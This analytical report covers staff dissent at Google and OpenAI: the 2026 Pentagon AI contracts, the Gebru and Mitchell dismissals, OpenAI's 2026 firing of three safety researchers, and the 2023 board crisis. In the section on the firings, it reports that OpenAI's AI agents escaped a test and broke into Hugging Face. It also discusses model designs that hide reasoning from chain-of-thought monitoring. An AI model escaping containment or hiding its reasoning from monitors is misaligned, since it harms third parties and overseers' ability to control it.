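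Employees protested, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. In early March he published new wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, later told the reporter Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. But he said OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract, so other clauses might undermine that guarantee.

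OpenAI quickly made a concession by tightening the contract's surveillance terms, but it kept the contract and did not adopt the kind of ban on autonomous weapons that Anthropic had sought. It is uncertain how much of the credit belongs to employees, because ChatGPT users were cancelling their subscriptions while staff were complaining.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, resigned over the agreement. She said that domestic surveillance and lethal autonomy deserved more deliberation than they got. She announced her departure on 7 March, several days after Altman had promised the changes, so it can't have caused them. Fortune (2026) knew of no other resignation at OpenAI over the deal when it reported on the dispute three days after her announcement.

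### Google's long refusal to answer

Google took two months longer than OpenAI to sign, which gave its staff more time to organise. Turner's account is one-sided and names people who disappointed him, but it describes the attempt in unusual detail.

He had begun in January with Google's sales to US immigration agencies. He decided against a petition because Google had already ignored a large one. He also thought 100 ordinary research engineers could quit without Google caring, because the work depends on a few people who are very hard to replace. So he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and co-lead of its Gemini models, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to use his influence, and several senior employees indicated they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai.

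Turner deliberately made the plan depend on one person. If ten senior people threaten to leave together, management can offer each a retention bonus. Once two or three accept, the others no longer know who is still committed, and each doubts that leaving alone would achieve anything. The threat can then collapse even though all ten meant it at the start. A threat from one indispensable person doesn't have this weakness, but the plan fails if that person decides not to make it.

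Dean did act in public on 9 March, when he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, along with other Google and OpenAI employees writing in a personal capacity. Turner does not say what Dean told him when they met, and infers from the outcome that Dean never threatened to resign. That is a reasonable guess, though Dean could have threatened to resign without changing the outcome.

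Turner also offered management a way to agree to a contract with limits. His 25-page proposal would have created a seven-member review body, answerable to the chief scientist, with two seats for the cloud division that sells to the military. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days. Managers could overrule it, but all AI staff would learn of it in a yearly report. Demis Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment from them. Meanwhile, senior managers assured him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

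On Monday 27 April, more than 600 employees sent Pichai an open letter. Many worked at DeepMind, and more than 20 were directors or vice presidents, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’*. They wanted Google to refuse all classified work, which went further than the February letter's demands. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) noted that Google had included limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its own proposal to the Pentagon. The signatories replied that limits were of little use if nobody at the company could check whether they were followed. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* quotes their warning that, without a ban on classified work, harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Turner thought a ban on classified work was the wrong line to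 draw, but signed because it was better than no line.

Google signed the agreement the same day. The leaked terms, summarised in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, allow the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". They state that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Bullock pointed out that this wording only signals that such uses are unwelcome, and that the Pentagon could go ahead with them without breaching the contract. Google has no right to veto lawful military decisions, and it agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. OpenAI said it had kept full control of its filters.

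A Google spokesperson called the deal an extension of an agreement from the previous November. Management did not announce the deal internally, though it told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military. A week later, the letter had around a thousand signatures. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had never heard of the letter because nobody at the company was talking about the negotiations.

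Staff pressure led to no visible change. It may have helped get the sentence about intended uses into the contract, but that sentence is not binding. Google stopped bidding for a separate drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review, so employees may have had some influence over work that more clearly involves weapons.

### The departures after April

Turner left in June. When he published his essay in July, he knew of only one other person who had left because of the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for the Android operating system. Mayrhofer said that Google's management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*).

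Dean, whose exit Turner had expected to be a disaster for Google, left in August, more than three months after the signing and too late to stop the deal. He did not publicly connect his departure with the Pentagon. The news came within minutes of Hassabis giving up his post as DeepMind's chief executive, and Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, attributes the upheaval at the laboratory mainly to its problems with products and morale.

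Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not "meaningful enough" for military and classified settings, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, objected to both Nimbus and the Pentagon agreement. She had stopped working the day after the news of the agreement, using a combination of sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Other London staff were by then trying to organise a union. Google responded to the resignations by defending its contract review process and its channels for raising concerns, and announced no change to the agreement.

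### What had changed since 2018

An obvious explanation is that more money was at stake. The closest indication of the size of the 2026 deals is the $200 million ceiling the Pentagon set in July 2025 for each of four AI suppliers, including Google.

| Contract | Reported value | Rough value per year to the company | Share of its annual revenue at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven (Google) | $15 million over 18 months | $10 million | 0.01% |
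| Army headsets (Microsoft) | Up to $21.9 billion over 10 years | Up to $2.2 billion | 1.3% |
| Nimbus (Google) | $1.2 billion over 7 years, for two companies | $86 million, if they share it equally | 0.03% |
| Pentagon AI agreement (Google) | Up to $200 million | At most $200 million | 0.05% |

The value of a contract matters somewhat. Suppose it costs $1 million to replace an engineer, the made-up figure used earlier, and managers expect 5% of a letter's signatories to resign. In 2018 they would have expected to lose 200 people, at a cost of $200 million, over a contract worth $10 million a year. In April 2026 they would have expected to lose 30 people, at a cost of $30 million, over an agreement worth up to $200 million. Far fewer people actually resigned both times. But Google could easily have afforded to give up any of its three contracts, so their value is at most part of the explanation.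 Only the Army headset contract was large enough to show up in a company's accounts.

The number of objectors shrank as well. Nearly 4,000 people signed in 2018, almost 5% of Google's staff. By 2026 the company had more than doubled in size, and the thousand who signed were about 0.5% of it. The later signatories were probably harder to replace on average, since so many came from DeepMind. But the researcher who spoke to Nolan said AI was reducing headcounts across the industry and making it harder to push back.

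Government pressure had changed much more. The Pentagon had let Google leave Maven, but in March 2026 it carried out its threat and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Hegseth at first claimed that military contractors would have to stop using Claude even in unrelated work, then backed down. Google had more at risk than one contract if it angered the administration, because it sold a great deal to other government departments and was fighting antitrust cases. Turner had warned managers about these pressures when they told him Google would hold out.

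The courts have since given companies only partial protection. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a law with a broader definition of risk. The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and cost lives, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). They also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic was challenging the decision in November, according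 to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Staff at Google and OpenAI were asking their companies to refuse that same term. Executives who agree would risk exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, and the court's ruling, if it stands, means that such an exclusion can be lawful.

Competition also made refusal less attractive to Google. Other companies had been ready to take on Maven too, but by 2026 rivals had publicly signed agreements with the Pentagon. OpenAI and xAI had agreed to similar terms before Google did, and on 1 May the Pentagon listed eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google's managers could therefore tell their staff that the Pentagon would have AI even if Google refused.

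In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had withdrawn from Maven in 2018 after staff protested, and that the employees' court brief supporting Anthropic had added to their doubts. This report is the best evidence that dissent had any effect on the 2026 negotiations, and the officials' reluctance may explain why the talks took so long. But customers worried about protest can also demand terms that make it harder for a company to withdraw later. Israel reportedly did so in the Nimbus contract by ruling out withdrawal under boycott pressure. In its Pentagon agreement, Google gave up any veto over lawful use.

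Maven was also easier for Google to leave, because the company only had to let a short contract run out. Google's staff knew roughly what the software did, and each leaked email gave them something new to object to. Under the 2026 agreement, the military runs Google's models on classified networks where the company can see little of how they are used, so employees may never learn about a use they would want to protest.

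## Dismissing the critics: Google's ethics researchers and later cases

When Google dismissed about 50 people over Project Nimbus in 2024, it openly linked the dismissals to a protest that it said had disrupted its offices. Companies more often say a critic lost their job for another reason, usually mishandling confidential information. The critic calls this a pretext, and outsiders can rarely see enough evidence to judge.

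A dismissed critic loses access to the meetings, mailing lists and documents through which they learned what the company was doing. Management also chooses who leaves and when, which it can't do with a resignation.

The people who remain have to reconsider their risks. Suppose an engineer would forfeit $500,000 in shares if she lost her job. If she thinks signing a protest letter carries a 1% risk of dismissal, the expected cost of signing is $5,000. If the company then dismisses a colleague who signed, she may raise her estimate to 10%, which increases the expected cost to $50,000.

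A dismissal can be a stronger warning to colleagues when the reason for it is unclear. If a company dismisses someone for breaking a clear rule, colleagues can follow the rule and keep criticising, but if they don't know what the offence was, cautious people will avoid everything the person did, including what was allowed. However, an unexplained dismissal also looks more like retaliation, so it may anger as many people as it frightens.

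The counterfactual test for a dismissal is whether the company would have dismissed somebody who did the same thing but had never criticised it.

### Google's organisers in 2019

In November 2019 Google dismissed four employees who had been active in internal protests: Laurence Berland, Rebecca Rivers, Paul Duke and Sophie Waldman. Rivers had opposed Google's work for the US border agency, and Berland had objected to how YouTube applied its hate speech rules. In a memo, Google accused the four of looking up and sharing business information they did not need for their jobs. Other activists replied that Google had only recently changed its document access rules, that the new rules were vague, and that reading other teams' documents was normal at the company.

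The next month Google dismissed Kathryn Spiers, who had used an internal browser tool to show colleagues a reminder of their right to organise. Google said she had misused a security tool without permission. Spiers said she had the approvals she needed.

US labour law forbids employers to punish staff for acting together over their working conditions, even if they have no union. In December 2020 the National Labor Relations Board issued a formal complaint accusing Google of interfering with protected organising. At first the complaint challenged only the dismissals of Berland and Spiers. It was an accusation by the agency's prosecutors, not a ruling, and in 2021 Google settled privately with Berland. Documents from the case revealed that Google had run an anti-union campaign called Project Vivian between 2018 and 2020. This shows that managers wanted to discourage organising, but not that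 they dismissed each of these people for it.

The case took a year to reach a formal complaint, and by then the five had long been out of the company. The same law generally does not protect managers, and both people at the centre of Google's next dispute were managers.

### The paper on large language models

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru was already well known for a 2018 study with MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini. They found that commercial software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph was wrong up to 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men.

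In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues worked with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, on a paper called *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Its subject was large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict words. Google already used one, BERT, in its search engine. The paper was mainly a survey of published research, and it made several separate arguments:

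- Training ever larger models uses a lot of energy and money, and the people who suffer most from climate change may get little in return. Bender and her colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives to bear the environmental cost of English-language models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi, their own language.
- Text from the internet over-represents some groups. In the United States, 67% of the users of Reddit, a discussion site whose links developers had used to choose training text, were men. Collections of text also become too large for anyone to document or check.
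- A language model strings words together according to how often they occur together, with no reference to what they mean. Readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust fluent text that nobody stands behind.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended weighing the costs before building a model, spending more on choosing and documenting the data, and studying approaches that did not depend on model size.

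Gebru submitted the paper for internal review in October, and Google approved it for submission to a conference. In November a vice president, Megan Kacholia, told her to withdraw it or remove the names of the Google employees.

Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's research division, gave the company's reasons in a memo to staff. He wrote that the paper had reached reviewers a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. He also said it ignored too much relevant research, including work on making large models more efficient and on reducing their biases.

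Dean had a point about efficiency. The paper repeated an earlier estimate that one method of designing a language model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2021 Dean and other Google researchers, with David Patterson as lead author, calculated that the estimate was about 88 times too high. But the estimate came from a published study, and academics usually handle such errors by asking for a correction. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

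Colleagues disputed the deadline explanation, reporting that nearly half of Google's research papers went to internal review with a day's notice or less. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. If they were right, Google had applied a stricter standard to a paper that criticised a technology it was selling. That is fairly good evidence on the counterfactual test, although it concerns how Google treated the paper rather than Gebru herself.

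### Whether Gebru resigned

Gebru replied that she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and what exactly they had objected to. Otherwise, she would work out a leaving date after her holiday. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, telling them that their diversity work was achieving nothing and that they should stop writing documents about it.

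On 2 December Kacholia wrote that Google could not meet Gebru's conditions and was accepting her resignation. Kacholia added that Gebru's employment would end immediately because parts of her email to the group were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Dean told staff that he respected Gebru's decision to resign. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

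The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Gebru had said she would leave if Google refused, and Google refused. But she had offered to discuss a departure date rather than setting one, and Google ended her employment before she could respond to its refusal. Kacholia's message also gave a disciplinary reason for the timing. So even if Gebru's email amounted to an offer to resign, Google made her leave that day.

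Her case also shows a risk of threatening to resign alone. The threat works only if the employer would rather keep the person than win the argument. Managers who already find the person troublesome can accept the resignation immediately and avoid calling it a dismissal.

### Mitchell's dismissal and the reaction

Mitchell publicly defended Gebru and began collecting evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her account. Axios reported that she had been using automated scripts to search her own messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru. On 19 February Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems.

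That is a more specific accusation than the one against Gebru, and a company could have good reason to dismiss someone who did this. But Mitchell was gathering material about a disputed dismissal, so she would probably not have run the searches if Google had handled Gebru's case differently. The Ethical AI team lost both its leaders in less than three months.

The reaction extended far beyond the Ethical AI team. *Standing with Dr. Timnit Gebru*, a letter published by the group behind the 2018 Google walkout, described the treatment of the paper as "unprecedented research censorship". The signatories wanted the managers responsible to explain their decision to the team and the public, and they wanted Google to commit to academic freedom. The letter was signed by 2,695 Google employees, about 2% of the workforce, and more than 4,300 people outside the company. Nine members of Congress wrote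 to Sundar Pichai to ask what had happened.

David Baker, a director who had worked at Google for 16 years, and Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, resigned over Gebru's treatment. Samy Bengio, a senior research manager to whom both Gebru and Mitchell had reported, announced his resignation in April 2021. He did not publicly give their departures as his reason, though he had said the previous December that he was stunned by what happened to Gebru. Two more members of the Ethical AI team, Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, left in 2022 to join a research institute Gebru had founded.

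Academics outside Google withdrew their cooperation. The conference that published the paper suspended the company's sponsorship in March 2021. Luke Stark, a Canadian professor, turned down a $60,000 research award from Google, and two roboticists withdrew from a Google workshop. In May, Black in AI (which Gebru had helped to found), Queer in AI and Widening NLP said they would no longer take Google's money. None of this cost Google much money, and nobody has measured whether it made hiring harder.

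### New procedures, same decisions

A week after Gebru left, Pichai apologised to staff for the doubts her departure had raised and promised a review. Google never published the findings. On 19 February 2021, the day it dismissed Mitchell, Dean announced that Google would adopt new procedures for sensitive departures, expand the human resources staff who worked on retention, and link the pay of its most senior managers partly to diversity goals. It would also simplify its review of research papers.

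Gebru's team had asked for Kacholia to be removed from their management chain. Google had just put Marian Croak in charge of its work on responsible AI, including their team. That May, Croak said the company would double its AI ethics staff to 200.

By then, complaints about research review had become wider. In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra check that year for papers on "sensitive topics", and that managers had told some scientists to strike a positive tone about the company's technology. At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean admitted the check was confusing. Google promised a questionnaire to help researchers see which reviews a project needed, and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules.

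These were all concessions on procedure, and staff pressure very probably caused them, because Google made several in direct response to Gebru's departure. But Google did not withdraw its objection to the paper or reinstate Gebru or Mitchell. When the conference published the paper in March 2021, Mitchell appeared under the joking pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and several contributors had removed their names at their employer's request. This report therefore grades the effect of staff pressure on the decisions that started the dispute as "no visible change".

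In May 2021 Google announced two new language models, LaMDA and MUM, for use in its products. The paper had recommended that companies weigh the risks before building such models. Google may have done so, but it plainly had not changed direction.

Under the clearer review rules, management could still decide what researchers published. In 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that Dean had told staff to share their discoveries only after Google had used them in products. The main reason was competition with OpenAI, not a wish to suppress criticism, but researchers still had less freedom under this rule than before the dispute.

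Google failed to suppress the paper. Before December 2020 it was an unpublished survey for a specialist conference. Google's attempt to have it withdrawn made "stochastic parrot" a common phrase for describing language models.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on a safety team, in April 2024 and accused him of leaking information. He disputed this, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

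In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI was badly protected against foreign spies, and had sent it to board members after a security incident. He said the company told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* that raising those concerns had not led to his departure.

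Aschenbrenner admits that he shared the document, so the dispute is about whether that was normal at OpenAI and whether his memo made managers less forgiving. It remains his word against the company's. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, finds Aschenbrenner credible and points out that the explicit reason OpenAI gave him made the company look worse. After that experience, a company might prefer to say less the next time.

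### Three dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on ways to supervise AI systems, and they disagreed with management about who could see what those systems were doing.

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read these steps for signs that a model is about to do something it shouldn't. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, with Wang as a co-author, which argued that companies should preserve this ability. By the summer of 2026 they were worried about new designs that would let a model do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody could read it.

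The *Wall Street Journal* reconstructed what happened in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, an investigation that appears in Hindustan Times. Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni wrote a similar one in August and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt the proposal.

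Korbak was also working with METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In July OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR investigate and made Korbak the main technical contact. Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while the vice president for research and safety wanted to protect OpenAI's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

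On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a secret technique that made its reasoning harder to see. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team questioned Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

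The researchers say that OpenAI gave them different reasons, none in writing. The table compares their accounts, taken from their letter, social media posts and statements to the *Journal*, with OpenAI's public statements.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job | Did not link the dismissals to METR; Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason |
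| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and removed sensitive details | Violations of clear rules on sensitive information |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source for The Information and argued that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules on how staff could work with outsiders, but did not ask for their jobs back.

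OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The Indian Express (2026) printed the full statement, in which the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations.

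OpenAI may have had ordinary reasons for acting as it did. The design of a leading model is very valuable to competitors, and Anthropic's own agreement with METR also excludes information about model designs. According to The Free Press Journal, someone had been arrested weeks earlier for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meetings. An employer also cannot check what an employee sent if the messages delete themselves. Companies often keep personnel matters private, even when the full story would help them.

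The deleted messages are weak evidence of a leak, though. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice across Silicon Valley, and if he is right, many people who leaked nothing use it too. Greenblatt denies leaking to the press. OpenAI's public statements accuse the researchers of mishandling information, but not of being The Information's source.

The researchers' claim about motive is also unproven. Korbak believes he lost his job because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni wrote that the three were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The dismissals followed both their criticism and the leak, so the timing fits the researchers' explanation and OpenAI's equally well. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires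 three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni later wrote that part of him hoped for a more innocent cause, a badly run investigation made worse by paranoia and lack of sleep.

The three would have a much stronger case if it turned out that OpenAI had let other employees stay after they used Signal or talked to outside researchers, but proof that the undisclosed breach was serious and deliberate would greatly strengthen OpenAI's case.

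A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. As at Google, management accepted requests about procedure without reconsidering the dismissals. These requests were easy to accept because OpenAI had already promised to admit outside assessors. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. All three researchers objected that the access fell short of the promise, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

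On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Citing the *New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. If that is accurate, OpenAI had good reason to want more such warnings. The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November.

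### Whether dismissals silence the people who remain

The most direct evidence of fear at OpenAI comes from the people it dismissed. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He was in a position to hear this, but he is a party to the dispute, and the colleagues are anonymous. In the days after the dismissals, thezvi found several former OpenAI employees criticising the company in public and no current ones commenting. Fear, legal advice or a belief that OpenAI was right would each explain the current employees' silence.

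The silence is still notable because OpenAI's researchers had been unusually outspoken. Korbak and colleagues wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition to slow the development of AI. Before his dismissal, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Research on other workplaces shows that employees can keep quiet even when nobody has been dismissed. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled feeling unable at least once to raise a concern with their boss. Their reasons included fear of punishment, fear of damaging relationships, and a sense that speaking up would achieve nothing. So some of OpenAI's staff would have kept quiet without the dismissals, and nobody has published a survey from before and after them that could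 show how much they added to the silence.

Dismissals did not end dissent at Google. About 200 DeepMind employees signed their letter against military contracts in May 2024, weeks after the Nimbus dismissals. But they circulated it internally, and in 2026 Alex Turner's group at DeepMind also began with a private petition. Staff may have learned to avoid the methods that had got colleagues fired, or these researchers might never have occupied an executive's office anyway.

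There is better evidence that dismissals can provoke protest. In 2019 about 200 Google workers demonstrated in San Francisco after the company suspended Rivers and Berland, though it dismissed both days later. Gebru's departure drew nearly as many staff signatures as the Maven letter had when a count was first published, and it led to resignations that the paper alone would not have caused. Some organisers of the Alphabet Workers Union, which went public a month after she left, cited her treatment among their reasons, but they had been organising in secret for more than a year.

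These protests were mostly about how Google treated its critics. Gebru and her colleagues had been asking whether companies should build ever larger language models, but after December 2020 thousands of people were asking who had reviewed her paper and whether she had resigned. Google could address many of those complaints with new procedures while it kept building the models.

Employees at Google in 2020 and OpenAI in 2026 may have reacted differently partly because of what they could check. Google's researchers could read Dean's memo and compare it with how the company had reviewed their own papers. OpenAI's staff know that there was a leak and that the company claims to have found a serious breach, but anyone who hasn't seen the evidence would take a risk by publicly defending the three. An accusation based on undisclosed evidence may therefore prevent a protest even among people who doubt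 it.

Employees' fear could also hinder the outside assessors whom OpenAI has now admitted, because they depend on employees to tell them where to look. Wang worries that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

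## When nearly all staff threatened to leave: OpenAI, November 2023

In November 2023, about 97% of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to resign. They wanted the board to bring back the chief executive it had just dismissed, and several of the company's top executives supported them. Within two days, they had most of what they wanted. By comparison, almost 5% of Google's staff signed the 2018 Maven letter, which aimed to stop a project.

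### The five days

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that promised to make advanced AI benefit everyone. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return, but the nonprofit's board stayed in control. The mission was meant to come before investors' profits, as explained in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the business magazine 中国企业家杂志 on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. The directors had no legal duty to investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive.

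On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman of the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, who worked at a policy research centre; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned the same day.

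Microsoft, which had put about $13 billion into OpenAI, and other investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. By Saturday night most employees, including Murati, had publicly backed Altman and Brockman, according to the newsletter SemiAnalysis. Meanwhile, the directors discussed a merger that would have put the leaders of Anthropic, a rival company, in charge of OpenAI, but the talks ended almost at once.

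Altman went to OpenAI's office on Sunday to negotiate. The board instead replaced Murati, who had been working to get him back, with Emmett Shear, former head of the video site Twitch. Just before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory, as Fortune (2023) reported.

The staff letter began circulating on Monday, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed it when nearly 500 people had signed. They wrote that they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone, unless all the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman were reinstated. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They included Murati, who signed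 first, and Sutskever, who now said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The other three directors held out until late on Tuesday, when they agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, although staff had demanded that every director leave. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive whom staff had suggested in their letter, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. Taylor (2023) wrote that the new board would focus on stabilising the company, recruiting more directors and improving governance.

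### Why the threat was credible

The case ended in a reversal and does fairly well on the counterfactual test. The directors resisted investors all weekend and hired Shear rather than give in, but they gave way within two days of the letter. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain had ended the crisis. Staff can't take all the credit, though, because Microsoft's job offer was a large part of why their threat worked.

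OpenAI could not have trained models or run ChatGPT with the 23 people who had not signed. Even if the directors thought each signatory was only 20% likely to leave, they had to expect to lose about 150 people, a fifth of the company. They had already lost Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, two leaders of the work on OpenAI's main models.

Microsoft was offering to hire everyone and let them keep working for Altman, whereas people who resign together usually scatter to different employers. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had the right to use its technology in Microsoft products (Antena 3, *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*), so staff could expect to resume much of the same work. Nadella's offer made it much easier for them to leave. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who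 resigned, Fortune (2023) reported.

Some employees later said they had never wanted to go. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes a former employee who told *Business Insider* that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". According to the technology site Wccftech, Microsoft had made only a verbal promise. One employee doubted that Microsoft would compensate staff for the OpenAI shares they would lose, and another said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft because it was so slow.

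But people may carry out a threat even when they would much rather not. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in OpenAI shares. If 5% of her colleagues leave, the shares keep most of their value and she has good reason to stay. If 90% leave, the shares are probably worth very little and the job at Microsoft looks better. Each new signature therefore made the other signers more likely to follow through.

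This also made it hard for the board to break up the group with retention bonuses, the tactic that Alex Turner feared at Google. OpenAI's directors had little time to arrange bonuses and few executives willing to help. A bonus would also have been a poor substitute for shares in a company that everyone else was leaving.

The people trying to hold OpenAI together took the risk of departures seriously. Nadella testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had been "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. Murati testified that she had feared losing researchers to DeepMind or Musk's xAI, and that she had planned to keep staff together partly by rallying them around Microsoft and Salesforce.

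### Why so many people signed

The evidence about the signatories' motives comes from what they did that weekend and what a few of them said later, because nobody surveyed them at the time.

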